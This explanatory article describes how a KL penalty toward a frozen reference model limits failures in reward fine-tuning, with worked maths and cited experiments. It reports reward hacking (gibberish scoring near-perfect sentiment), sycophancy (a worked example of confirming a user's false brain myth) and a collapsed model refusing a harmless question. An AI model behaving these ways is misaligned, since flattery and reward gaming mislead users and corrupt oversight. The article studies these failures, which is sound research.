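# How a reference model limits sycophancy, mode collapse and loss of fluency in chat models fine-tuned on a reward

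## Reward fine-tuning and the reference model

A reference model is a frozen copy of a language model that developers keep for comparison with the one they are training. Training pushes the new model towards a higher reward, and developers subtract a penalty from that reward when the probabilities the new model assigns to a text move away from the reference model's. Lambert reports in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most systems for training on human feedback still used this penalty in 2026. Some newer recipes for tool-using agents leave it out, according to Lambert's *Lecture 10*.

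The penalty exists because the reward only approximates human judgement. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so developers train a second network to imitate human judgements and use its output as the score. That network makes mistakes, and a chat model trained hard enough to maximise the score will end up exploiting them, which can produce gibberish, monotony or flattery.

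### How developers make a chat model

Given a passage, a language model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on an enormous body of text, mostly from the internet, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. To produce a response, the software samples one token, appends it to the passage and repeats. A pretrained model can reproduce grammar, facts and many styles of writing, but it does not reliably answer questions. It may continue a question with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

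*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned one such model, GPT-3, into a general assistant called InstructGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses. It then trained GPT-3 to predict those examples on about 13,000 prompts, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Labellers then ranked batches of four to nine model responses to the same prompt, and the team used rankings from some 33,000 prompts to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a single number.

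Researchers derive scores from people's rankings because people are poor at giving scores directly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in early experiments, people had trouble making consistent fine distinctions when asked for an absolute score, but found it easier to choose the best of several responses.

The last step is reinforcement learning, for which InstructGPT's team used another 31,000 prompts with no human labels. The chat model wrote a response to each prompt, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO) changed the chat model's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. Labellers preferred responses from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

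### From comparisons to a score

To get from "this response is better than that one" to a number, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. It gives every response a hidden score $r$ and ties the probability that a person prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$, for a prompt $x$, to the gap between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

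Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, a curve that rises from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response one point ahead wins about 73% of the time, and one three points ahead wins about 95%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, since the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) pointed out this similarity when it applied the formula to human judgements of short video clips.

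Fitting the reward model means inferring scores from the labellers' choices. The training loss for each comparison is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the response the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the other response, so the loss falls as the preferred response's score rises relative to the other's. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, adding ten points to every response changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues therefore had to choose a zero point, and they shifted the scores so that the labellers' own demonstrations averaged 0.

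*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, one number captures them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and it makes no difference which annotator did the comparing. Real preferences violate these assumptions. Someone might prefer A to B because it is more accurate, B to C because it is shorter, and C to A because it is friendlier. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) attributes such cycles to different qualities deciding different comparisons, and adds that pairwise choices alone cannot reveal how many kinds of annotator produced the data. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some labellers' choices predicted the other labellers' choices about 70% of the time, which is well above chance but far from a measurement of quality.

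Unlike disagreement and cycles, a consistent bias does not show up as a poor fit. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that if labellers reliably favour a familiar format, Bradley–Terry scores can represent that preference perfectly, even though it is not what the labellers would value on reflection. A steady preference for agreement would likewise be scored as merit, and more data of the same kind would not remove the bias.

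### Policy, reference and KL divergence

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy. It defines a probability distribution over responses, where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, defines the same kind of distribution, but its weights never change. It is usually the supervised fine-tuned model from which the policy starts, so the two are identical at the first step of reinforcement learning.

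The standard measure of how far they have since moved apart is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose that a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and that the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The divergence is then

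$$0.9 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} + 0.1 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} \approx 0.529 - 0.161 = 0.368 \text{ nats.}$$

If the reference model had given A a probability of only 0.01, a policy with the same final probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 would have a divergence of about 3.82 nats, ten times as much. The divergence is large when the policy often produces things the reference model would almost never produce.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. Swapping them in the first example gives 0.511 nats instead of 0.368. This asymmetry is one reason KL divergence is not a true distance, although practitioners often call it one. The form above, usually called the reverse KL divergence, averages over the policy's own responses. Real prompts have too many possible responses to add up, so developers estimate the average from samples.

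Training with the penalty then means looking for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

that is, the average reward minus $\beta$ times the average divergence. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the exchange rate between reward and drift. Return to the example in which the reference model splits its probability evenly, and let A score 1 and B score 0. Staying at the reference earns an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty. Moving to 0.9 and 0.1 earns 0.9 and costs 0.368$\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$ the move pays handsomely, with a net value of 0.863. At $\beta = 2$ the net value is 0.164, and the policy would have done better not to move at all. For any $\beta$ above zero the best compromise has an exact form, which is the reference model with its probabilities reweighted according to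 reward.

The penalty depends only on the probabilities that the policy and the reference model assign to a response, not on the response's quality. A brilliant answer and a string of nonsense receive the same penalty if the reference model assigns them equal probability and the policy does too. The penalty can therefore protect only what the reference model already does well.

### Three failures

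Overoptimisation is training a model past the point where a higher reward-model score still means better responses. It can harm a chat model in several ways, including sycophancy, mode collapse and loss of fluency.

Loss of fluency is the most visible of the three problems because the output stops being readable language. Lambert mentions repeated text, sudden switches of language and many special characters. In *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019) trained a chatbot without a penalty, and it asked its user, "where did you say to me?"

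In mode collapse, a model concentrates its probability on a few responses when many would be good. If asked a hundred times to name a cat, a collapsed model might answer "Luna" ninety-five times. Any single answer looks fine, so a user who asks once would not notice the problem.

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. For example, a model might correctly say that 17 × 6 is 102, then apologise when the user insists it is 112.

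Sycophancy, mode collapse and loss of fluency can occur separately, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. A sycophantic model can apologize for a correct answer in faultless English, and it could word the apology differently each time and still be wrong. Varied replies can also lack fluency. When Jaques and colleagues asked people to rate six chatbots on a seven-point scale, the bot with the worst fluency score (1.87) had the second-best diversity score (3.13). The margins of error on diversity were wide, so its exact rank means little, but its replies were varied because they were close to random.

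### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than chat models. Control theorists had studied it under the name KL control, in which an agent pursues a reward but is penalised for any departure from a prior pattern of behaviour. In *Sequence Tutor*, Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) extended it to neural networks that generate sequences. They trained a small network on melodies from 30,000 songs and found that it repeated notes too often. They then trained it further on a reward based on textbook rules of composition (stay in key, resolve leaps, do not repeat a note too often), with a penalty for diverging from a frozen copy of the original network. Their objective divides the reward by a constant $c$ instead of multiplying the divergence by $\beta$, which is equivalent to the objective above with $\beta = c$.

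The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost nothing. A comparison network trained on the rules alone, with no frozen copy, retained little of what the original network had learned from the songs. The original network gave the comparison network's notes an average log probability of −3.65, about what notes picked at random from the 38 available actions would get. Listeners preferred the melodies of all three versions that used the frozen copy to those of the original network, but they did not rate the rules-only network. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the frozen copy preserved what the network had learned than that it made the music more pleasant.

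In 2019, Jaques and colleagues trained chatbots on a reward based mostly on how people reacted in conversation, such as whether they replied positively, how long they kept talking and whether they laughed, with a bonus for asking questions. Without a penalty for diverging from the reference model, a bot learned to ask a question every turn and to run on to the maximum length, mostly in garbled phrases. With the penalty, the bots wrote plausible English and scored between 3.24 and 3.73 for fluency, against 2.36 for the version trained on reward alone. They also became polite and cheerful, apparently because cheerfulness had drawn warm replies in the training data. People reacted more positively to them than to the model they had started from, but did not rate their quality any higher. Nobody tested whether the bots would endorse a false statement, so this cannot yet be called sycophancy.

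Ziegler and colleagues extended the penalty to a large pretrained language model, a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, with a reward model learned from human comparisons. They wanted the penalty to spread the policy's probability over more responses, to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, and, in writing tasks where labellers judged only style, to keep the text coherent and on topic. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used a supervised fine-tuned model as the reference. They likewise wanted to deter the policy from "collapsing to a single mode" and to keep its summaries close to those the reward model had seen in training. InstructGPT's developers added the penalty to limit overoptimisation.

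Preserving fluency and variety was thus a stated purpose of the penalty on drift from an earlier model from the beginning. Preventing sycophancy was included only to the extent that sycophancy is a mistake the reward model makes on unfamiliar text. If the comparisons used to train the reward model already favor agreement, keeping the policy close to familiar text will not remove that preference from the score. The remaining questions are how the penalty affects each failure, and why it should work better against loss of fluency than against mode collapse or sycophancy.

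## What happens without a reference model

Without the penalty, the only objective of training is to maximize the average reward $\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)]$. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) shows that a language model that fully achieved this objective would give the highest-scoring response a probability of 1 and every other response 0.

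A policy's average reward is highest when it writes only the highest-scoring responses, because any lower-scoring response pulls the average down. If a reward model scores one poem about rain at 1.00 and another at 0.99, a policy that writes each half the time averages 0.995, while one that always writes the first averages 1.00. The optimal policy therefore never writes the second poem, even though few readers could say which was better. If the two poems tie, every mixture of them has the same average reward, so the objective doesn't favour keeping both.

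Korbak and colleagues argue that the optimal policy would still produce only the single best response even if the reward matched human preferences exactly and training sampled evenly from all possible texts instead of from those the policy tends to write. They therefore distinguish this collapse from reward hacking, in which a policy earns a high score by exploiting errors in the reward.

Korbak and colleagues give reasons to preserve a model's whole distribution even for tasks such as translation, where a user may want only one good output, though they concede that there is a case for seeing collapse as harmless there. A large model's probabilities often match how frequently it is right, so collapse destroys a usable measure of its uncertainty. A model's single most probable output is also often poor. People can get better answers by drawing several samples and taking the most common one,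 but this doesn't help if the samples are all identical.

The result describes an end point, and real training usually stops short of it. A simplified policy, with one adjustable weight for each response, shows the direction of travel. Gradient ascent on the average reward changes the weight of response $y$ at a rate proportional to

$$\pi(y \mid x)\,\big(r(x,y) - \bar r\big),$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's current average reward. Responses that score above the average gain weight and the others lose it. Because of the factor $\pi(y \mid x)$, a fairly good response that the policy already gives often can gain faster than an excellent one that it almost never gives. A collapsing model may therefore settle on something quite ordinary.

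With a learned reward, a policy can also exploit the reward model's mistakes, which are most likely on text unlike the reward model's training data. A more accurate reward model would reduce this exploitation, but the policy would still tend towards a single response. If the highest-scoring string happens to be nonsense, the two problems combine and the policy collapses onto nonsense.

### Gibberish that scores 99.97%

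In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues trained a GPT-2 model to continue passages from books in a positive tone. For this test they replaced the human labellers with a classifier trained on Amazon reviews, and the reward was the classifier's log odds that the text was positive. The paper shows two continuations for each of three passages, from a version trained without the KL penalty. All six are an exclamation mark followed by "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", although one of the passages is about whether a missing man was on an aircraft that exploded. The average score was about +8, which means the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

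They also tried a cheaper remedy, a bonus for entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its probability. The comparison is informative because the KL penalty contains an entropy bonus of its own:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big], \qquad H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\log \pi(y \mid x).$$

The entropy $H(\pi)$ is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more responses. The reference term is higher when the policy produces responses that are probable under the reference model. In their earlier work on dialogue, Jaques and colleagues expected the reference term to keep the wording realistic and the entropy term to stop a chatbot from repeating a few replies.

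Ziegler and colleagues' entropy run kept the entropy term and dropped the reference term. The continuations now differed from one another, but they were still gibberish, with strings such as "Love this ride instantly tightly", and they scored just as well. The entropy target was 30 nats, equivalent to an even choice among about ten trillion continuations, and there are easily enough meaningless strings to supply that much variety. Without the reference term to keep its outputs close to real language, a policy can thus avoid collapse and still lose its fluency.

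With the full penalty, models trained on the same kind of reward wrote recognisable English prose. In one continuation, a man is "a real hero to the people in town" and, in the next sentence, a real hero again. The text is a little repetitive, but it fits the story.

### What the penalty let through

The main experiments used human labellers instead of a classifier. In the two writing tasks, the model continued book excerpts in a happy or vividly descriptive style. Ziegler and colleagues adjusted $\beta$ during training to hold the divergence near 10 nats for happiness and 6 for description. After only 5,000 comparisons, labellers preferred the trained model's continuation to the original model's for 88% of excerpts in the happiness task and 86% in the description task.

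The printed samples from the trained model seem less varied, though. For two of the three excerpts in the happiness task, somebody smiles in every continuation. In one scene, a police constable smiles at his visitors in all three versions. Six samples prove little, but they suggest that a model can start repeating the same device even when the penalty is strong enough to preserve grammar.

Summarisation gave a clearer case. The team trained models on 60,000 human labels to summarise Reddit posts and news articles, again with the penalty. The models copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Labellers still preferred these summaries to human-written ones in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. They slightly preferred an even simpler method, copying the source's first three sentences.

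Ziegler and colleagues give two explanations for the copying. The instructions told labellers to mark down inaccuracy but did not mention copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate. In a check of 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries, 26 and 29 were accurate, compared with 6 of 30 on each for the untrained model. Copying is also quick to verify, so labellers in a hurry may have used it as a shortcut for judging summaries. In either case, the reward model learned what labellers chose, and the policy learned to produce what the reward model scored highly. A copied sentence is fluent, so a penalty for unlikely text would do little to discourage it.

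When training started from a model that had already learned to summarise from human examples, whole-sentence copying fell to 6% on Reddit posts and 30% on news. Accuracy also fell, to 11 out of 30 summaries on Reddit posts and 20 out of 30 on news, because this model paraphrased badly and sometimes swapped names.

A coding error during the project separated fluency from quality even more sharply. It reversed the sign of the reward, which would normally have produced incoherent text, but it also reversed the sign of the penalty, so training still held the model close to natural language. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, and overnight the model learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening. Ziegler and colleagues described the result as "not gibberish but maximally bad output".

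### One answer for every question

The gibberish came from an early model and a crude reward. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) made a comparison in a setup closer to a modern chat model. It started from Meta's 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-7B and used a reward model trained on human comparisons of assistant responses. The method replaces reinforcement learning with repeated filtering. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt, then trains on the one the reward model scores highest before moving to the next prompt. The training loss can include a forward KL penalty, which averages over the reference model's outputs, so its coefficient is not directly comparable with the $\beta$ of other experiments.

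The team compared a run with a penalty coefficient of 0 to one with a coefficient of 0.35. To measure collapse, they took pairs of responses to prompts from the same dataset and used METEOR, a score designed for checking machine translations, to calculate how much their wording overlapped. Without the penalty, the model earned the highest reward, but its responses became very similar to one another. With the penalty, the reward levelled off slightly lower, and the overlap stayed almost the same as before training.

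The unpenalised model gave nearly the same reply to almost every deliberately provocative question and to some harmless ones. Asked how an ice cream machine dispenses ice cream, it replied that the conversation could not continue because the user's content "violates our community standards", then repeated that it hoped everyone would share acceptable content. Two of the five datasets of training prompts consisted largely of attempts to provoke bad behaviour, for which a refusal is often a good response. The model had probably learned one reply that scored acceptably on many prompts and extended it to prompts where it made no sense.

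METEOR overlap detects this kind of sameness across different questions, but is much less informative about mode collapse in repeated answers to one question. The main comparison is also based on two runs. A wider set of runs, with coefficients from 0 to 0.5 and five random seeds, showed that a model with prior supervised fine-tuning could achieve high reward and still give varied responses over a broader range of coefficients.

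Mukobi and colleagues also varied the penalty in ordinary PPO training and found that reward and drift did not simply trade off. The average score was −2.86 with no penalty, rose to −1.85 at a coefficient of 0.2, and fell back to −2.13 at 0.4. They attribute the poor scores at low coefficients to unstable training. A model trained without a penalty can therefore deteriorate even if it has neither exploited a flaw in the reward nor converged on the highest-scoring response, perhaps because its updates damaged it.

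### How researchers measure lost fluency

People recognise broken text immediately, but having them check it is slow, so most experiments rely on automatic measures. Korbak and colleagues mention perplexity, entropy and the frequency of repetitions. All three can have normal values even when the text is bad.

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

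$$\exp\!\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the scoring model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 32 means the scoring model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had chosen evenly among 32 tokens. Gibberish usually has a high perplexity. Clichés and loops can have a very low one, because after a phrase has appeared three times its fourth appearance is easy to predict. Original writing can also look worse than dull writing. If the scoring model is the reference model itself, a good result is close to guaranteed, since the penalty already pushes the policy towards text the reference model finds probable.

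A simple check for repetition counts the pairs of adjacent words that occur more than once in a response. It catches loops but misses nonsense that doesn't repeat, and it penalizes text that repeats for good reason, such as a legal contract. The check and perplexity can also rank models differently. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to write negative, informal text, using several ways of combining the two rewards. One version had a perplexity of 98.9 and a duplicate-pair rate of 0.165. Another did better on perplexity, at 32.3, but worse on repetition, at 0.280. These figures probably omit the worst cases, because the team discarded any run whose final KL divergence exceeded 20, having found that large divergences tended to accompany repetitive reward hacking.

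De Langis and colleagues also describe a case that both measures would miss. A model trained to be positive could answer every prompt with "This is great, I love it!" The sentence is fluent and does not repeat itself, so the problem appears only when someone compares responses to different prompts.

Measuring entropy would reveal that stock reply, since a policy that always says the same thing has an entropy of zero. But low entropy is appropriate when a question has only one good answer, and the gibberish from Ziegler and colleagues' entropy run shows that a policy can have high entropy and still produce nonsense. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) recommends watching several signs together, including responses getting shorter, a falling share of distinct word sequences and a rapidly growing divergence from the reference model.

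Researchers still check automatic scores against human judgement. In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges*, Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues (2025) studied Norwegian, which has little chat training data. They hired five native speakers to compare the fluency of 300 pairs of responses, which took each person 15 to 20 hours. The speakers preferred a model trained by reinforcement learning to one trained on machine-translated examples in 67.5% of comparisons. The team then built an automatic fluency scorer, which matched the speakers' clear preferences 85.5% of the time.

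They used that scorer to test whether the model that supplies the reward needs to be fluent itself. Eight language models, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%, each served as the judge. The policies trained on their verdicts all scored between 92% and 94%. The judges graded qualities such as correctness, safety and conciseness, and their instructions did not include fluency.

Samuel and colleagues attribute this stability to training the policy only on its own text. That cannot be enough, because Ziegler and colleagues' policy also trained on its own text and ended up producing gibberish. The Norwegian training included a KL penalty with $\beta = 0.01$, which may have helped. The choice of reward probably mattered too. The sentiment classifier gave "easily easily easily" nearly full marks, but a language model asked whether an answer is correct and concise would give it a low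 mark.

### Recent comparisons

Few tests compare recent chat models with and without the penalty. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) comes close, but it lowers the penalty without removing it. The reward is all or nothing, depending on whether a response contains factual errors. At $\beta = 0.001$, the model learned to give very short, uninformative answers, which had few errors because they made few claims. A test of grammar could easily have missed this failure. At $\beta = 0.003$, the model stayed informative and still made fewer errors than before training.

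Most other recent comparisons use tasks with a verifiable reward, which is computed by a check such as running a unit test or matching the correct final answer. Several find that the penalty makes little difference. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), a small Qwen model averaged 53.4% on five sets of maths problems when trained with the penalty and 54.0% without it. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) reports that a translation model improved without the penalty too, although its responses grew longer. One reason, according to *Improving Consistency*, is that a rule-based check contains no learned reward model for the policy to exploit. However, these studies mostly measured success at the task, and an accuracy score would not show whether a model reached the right number through ugly or repetitive reasoning.

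A model can also collapse towards a single response when its reward comes from a correct check. *ReToolSQL* (2026) trained a Gemma 4 model to write database queries. Without a penalty, the policy's entropy collapsed within about 40 steps, after which accuracy stopped improving. With a penalty of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and none after that, entropy fell more slowly and accuracy kept rising for longer. Early collapse held back accuracy here because a policy that always tries the same approach has little chance of discovering a better one.

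*Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) measured repetition while varying the penalty on tokens the model was already nearly certain about. With no penalty, entropy dropped quickly, repeated phrases became more common, and the model scored 26.6 on a set of programming problems. A penalty coefficient of 0.001 raised the score to 29.4, but 0.005 brought it back down to 26.2 because the model learned too slowly.

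The penalty is least effective when the reward favours collapse. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studied training that rewards a model for being certain of its own answers, which it can achieve by concentrating its probability on a few outputs. A penalty coefficient of 0.005 only moderately reduced the collapse of a 1.5-billion-parameter model. *Improving Consistency* rewarded a model for giving matching answers to differently worded versions of a question, although trivial or wrong answers can also match perfectly. For long answers with no answer key, it used a larger coefficient of 0.05. It recommends choosing the coefficient by judged accuracy, because the consistency reward always rises as the penalty shrinks.

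Other techniques can sometimes replace a reference model. *Kevin* (2025) trained a model to write code for graphics processors. During training, the model produced nonsensical and repetitive outputs, which suggested instability. Adding a KL penalty of 0.001 stopped the reward from rising, but strictly limiting the size of each update to the model's weights solved the problem without a reference model.

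## How the penalty works and how it is computed

Without a penalty, the best possible policy always writes the highest-scoring response, but with a penalty it keeps every response the reference model might give and changes only how often it gives each one. The exact proportions follow from a few lines of algebra.

### The tilted distribution

For a single prompt, training with the penalty maximises

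$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}.$$

Both sums weight each response by $\pi(y)$, so they combine into one. Taking $-\beta$ outside leaves

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right].$$

Because $r/\beta$ equals $\log e^{r/\beta}$, the reward can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(\pi) = -\beta \sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

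This has the shape of a KL divergence, except that the terms $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ do not add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, turns them into a proper distribution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the objective becomes

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

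$Z$ does not depend on the policy, so maximising the penalised reward means minimising the KL divergence from $\pi^*$. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Lambert calls $\pi^*$ the reward-tilted reference, or tilted distribution for short. A large $\beta$ keeps it close to the reference model, while a small $\beta$ concentrates it on the highest-scoring responses. In the earlier example, where two responses score 1 and 0 and the reference model produces them equally often, the tilted distribution gives the better response a probability of 62% at $\beta = 2$ and 99.995% at $\beta = 0.1$.

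The tilt multiplies the reference probability, so a response with a reference probability of zero would stay at zero. However, language models give every token a nonzero probability, so every string remains possible.

### A user with a false belief

Suppose a user writes that people use only 10% of their brains and asks the model to confirm it. For simplicity, this example has only three possible replies, and its numbers are invented. A correction has a probability of 0.6 under the reference model and a reward of 1. A reply that agrees has a probability of 0.4 and a reward of 1.5, because the reward model has learned to score agreement slightly higher. A string of nonsense has a probability of one in a billion, but the reward model mistakenly gives it a reward of 4.

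At $\beta = 1$, the correction's weight is $0.6 \times e^{1} = 1.631$ and the agreeing reply's is $0.4 \times e^{1.5} = 1.793$. The nonsense gets $10^{-9} \times e^{4}$, which is about 0.00000005. Dividing by the total of 3.424 gives agreement 52% and the correction 48%. Smaller values of $\beta$ produce very different mixtures:

| | Correction | Agreement | Nonsense | Drift in nats | Average reward |
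|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 60% | 40% | 0.0000001% | 0 | 1.20 |
| $\beta = 1$ | 48% | 52% | 0.000002% | 0.03 | 1.26 |
| $\beta = 0.25$ | 17% | 83% | 0.005% | 0.39 | 1.42 |
| $\beta = 0.1$ | 0.006% | 0.6% | 99.4% | 20.6 | 3.99 |

To produce the nonsense string every time, the policy would have to drift by $\ln(10^9)$, or about 20.7 nats. At $\beta = 0.25$ the penalty for that drift is 5.2 points, but the policy could gain at most 2.8, the difference between the string's score and the reference model's average. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is only 2.1 points, less than the possible gain. Agreeing every time would take a drift of only $\ln(1/0.4)$, or 0.92 nats.

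The agreeing reply becomes more likely than the correction once $\beta$ falls below about 1.23, and nonsense becomes more likely than agreement only below about 0.126. Between those values, successful training produces a fluent model that usually confirms the user's mistake. A $\beta$ above 1.23 would keep the correction more likely than agreement, but a half-point difference in reward could then change the odds between two replies by a factor of at most 1.5, which would restrict good changes as much as bad ones.

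The penalty blocks replies that the reference model almost never gives, but the reference model flatters users too often for the penalty to block flattery. If the reference model agreed with such users only 5% of the time, the policy at $\beta = 0.25$ would agree 28% of the time instead of 83%. Fixing the reward would reduce agreement more. If the two scores were swapped, so that the correction earned 1.5 and agreement earned 1, the policy would correct the user 92% of the time with the same $\beta$ and the original reference model.

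A model can also come to agree more often without writing any worse. Brown, Wells and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*, set out a version of the tilt that applies to each token:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\,e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\beta}.$$

Here $s$ is the text so far, $a$ is a candidate next token, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward the policy can expect after choosing that token, minus the penalties still to come. $V(s)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that every agreeing reply begins with "Yes" and every correction with "Actually", and that all replies of the same kind earn the same reward. At $\beta = 0.25$ the probability of "Yes" rises from 40% to 83%. After the first token, every continuation earns the same reward, so the remaining tokens have exactly the same probabilities as in the reference model.

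### Prior and evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with new evidence. The reference model is the prior, $e^{r/\beta}$ is the evidence, and the tilted distribution is the posterior. The match is exact if $\beta = 1$ and the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. In that case, drawing texts from the reference model and keeping each one with that probability produces the tilted distribution.

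On this reading, $\beta$ sets how much weight the evidence gets. When $\beta = 0.1$, dividing the reward by $\beta$ raises $e^{r}$ to the tenth power, which would be the correct update for ten independent pieces of evidence that all point the same way. The reward model provides only one piece of evidence, which carries all of the model's biases, so a low $\beta$ treats the reward model as far more reliable than it is.

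Korbak and colleagues argue that penalised training preserves fluency and variety because its target is a Bayesian update of the reference model's own distribution. But an update on strong enough evidence can leave almost nothing of the prior, as the last row of the table shows. They concede that the theory is of little help in choosing settings such as $\beta$.

The Bayesian view distinguishes a bad target, such as one that results from a reward favouring agreement, from a failure of training to reach a good target. Ziegler and colleagues measured how far training fell short of the target in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, using the automatic sentiment score as the reward. They estimated the tilted distribution's average reward by sampling many continuations from the reference model and weighting each by $e^{r/\beta}$. After training on two million continuations, the policy still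 fell well short of the best reward possible for its amount of drift, although longer training closed most of the gap.

Sampling and reweighting needs no training, but it requires too many samples to be practical when the target is far from the reference model. Finding the nonsense string in the example would require drawing about a billion replies. Developers therefore train a policy to approximate the target.

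### One training step

In Lambert's short code for the calculation, the policy generates a response to a prompt, one token at a time. The code then runs the response through both the policy and the reference model to get the log probability that each assigns to every token. For each token, it subtracts the reference model's log probability from the policy's, then adds up the differences. The total is the log-ratio of the whole response, because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities.

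Consider a three-token response. The policy gives the tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gives them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3. The log-ratios are 0.693, 0 and 1.099, which add up to 1.792. If the reward model scores the response 1.5 and $\beta$ is 0.05, the net reward is

$$1.5 - 0.05 \times 1.792 \approx 1.41.$$

The training algorithm then uses this net reward in place of the reward model's score. In standard PPO, the reward model's score applies only at the final token, while the penalty applies at every token. Brown and colleagues point out that the divergence between whole responses equals the expected sum of the divergences at each token. Small differences therefore add up over a long response. Ziegler and colleagues' target of 10 nats for the happiness task allowed an average of about 0.4 nats per token over 24-token continuations.

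A log-ratio can be negative. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.3 and the reference model gives it 0.6, the token contributes −0.693 to the penalty, and subtracting this negative value raises the net reward. The expected value of the log-ratio under the policy is never negative, but *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* notes that the average over a set of samples can be, because the individual values vary so much.

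### Three ways to estimate the divergence

A noisy estimate makes training noisier, so practitioners often replace the plain log-ratio with something steadier. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a blog post that many later implementations follow, compared three estimators. Write $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/\pi(y)$ for the reference probability of a sampled response or token divided by its policy probability. Then

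$$k_1 = -\log\rho, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log\rho)^2, \qquad k_3 = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

$k_1$ is the plain log-ratio. Its average is exactly the KL divergence, but about half of the individual values are negative when the two distributions are close. $k_2$ is never negative, but its average differs slightly from the KL divergence. $k_3$ adds $\rho - 1$ to $k_1$. Over the policy's own samples $\rho$ averages 1, so the added term doesn't change the mean. The added term also tends to be large when $k_1$ is low, which makes the values vary less. $k_3$ is never negative because $\log\rho$ is never greater than $\rho - 1$.

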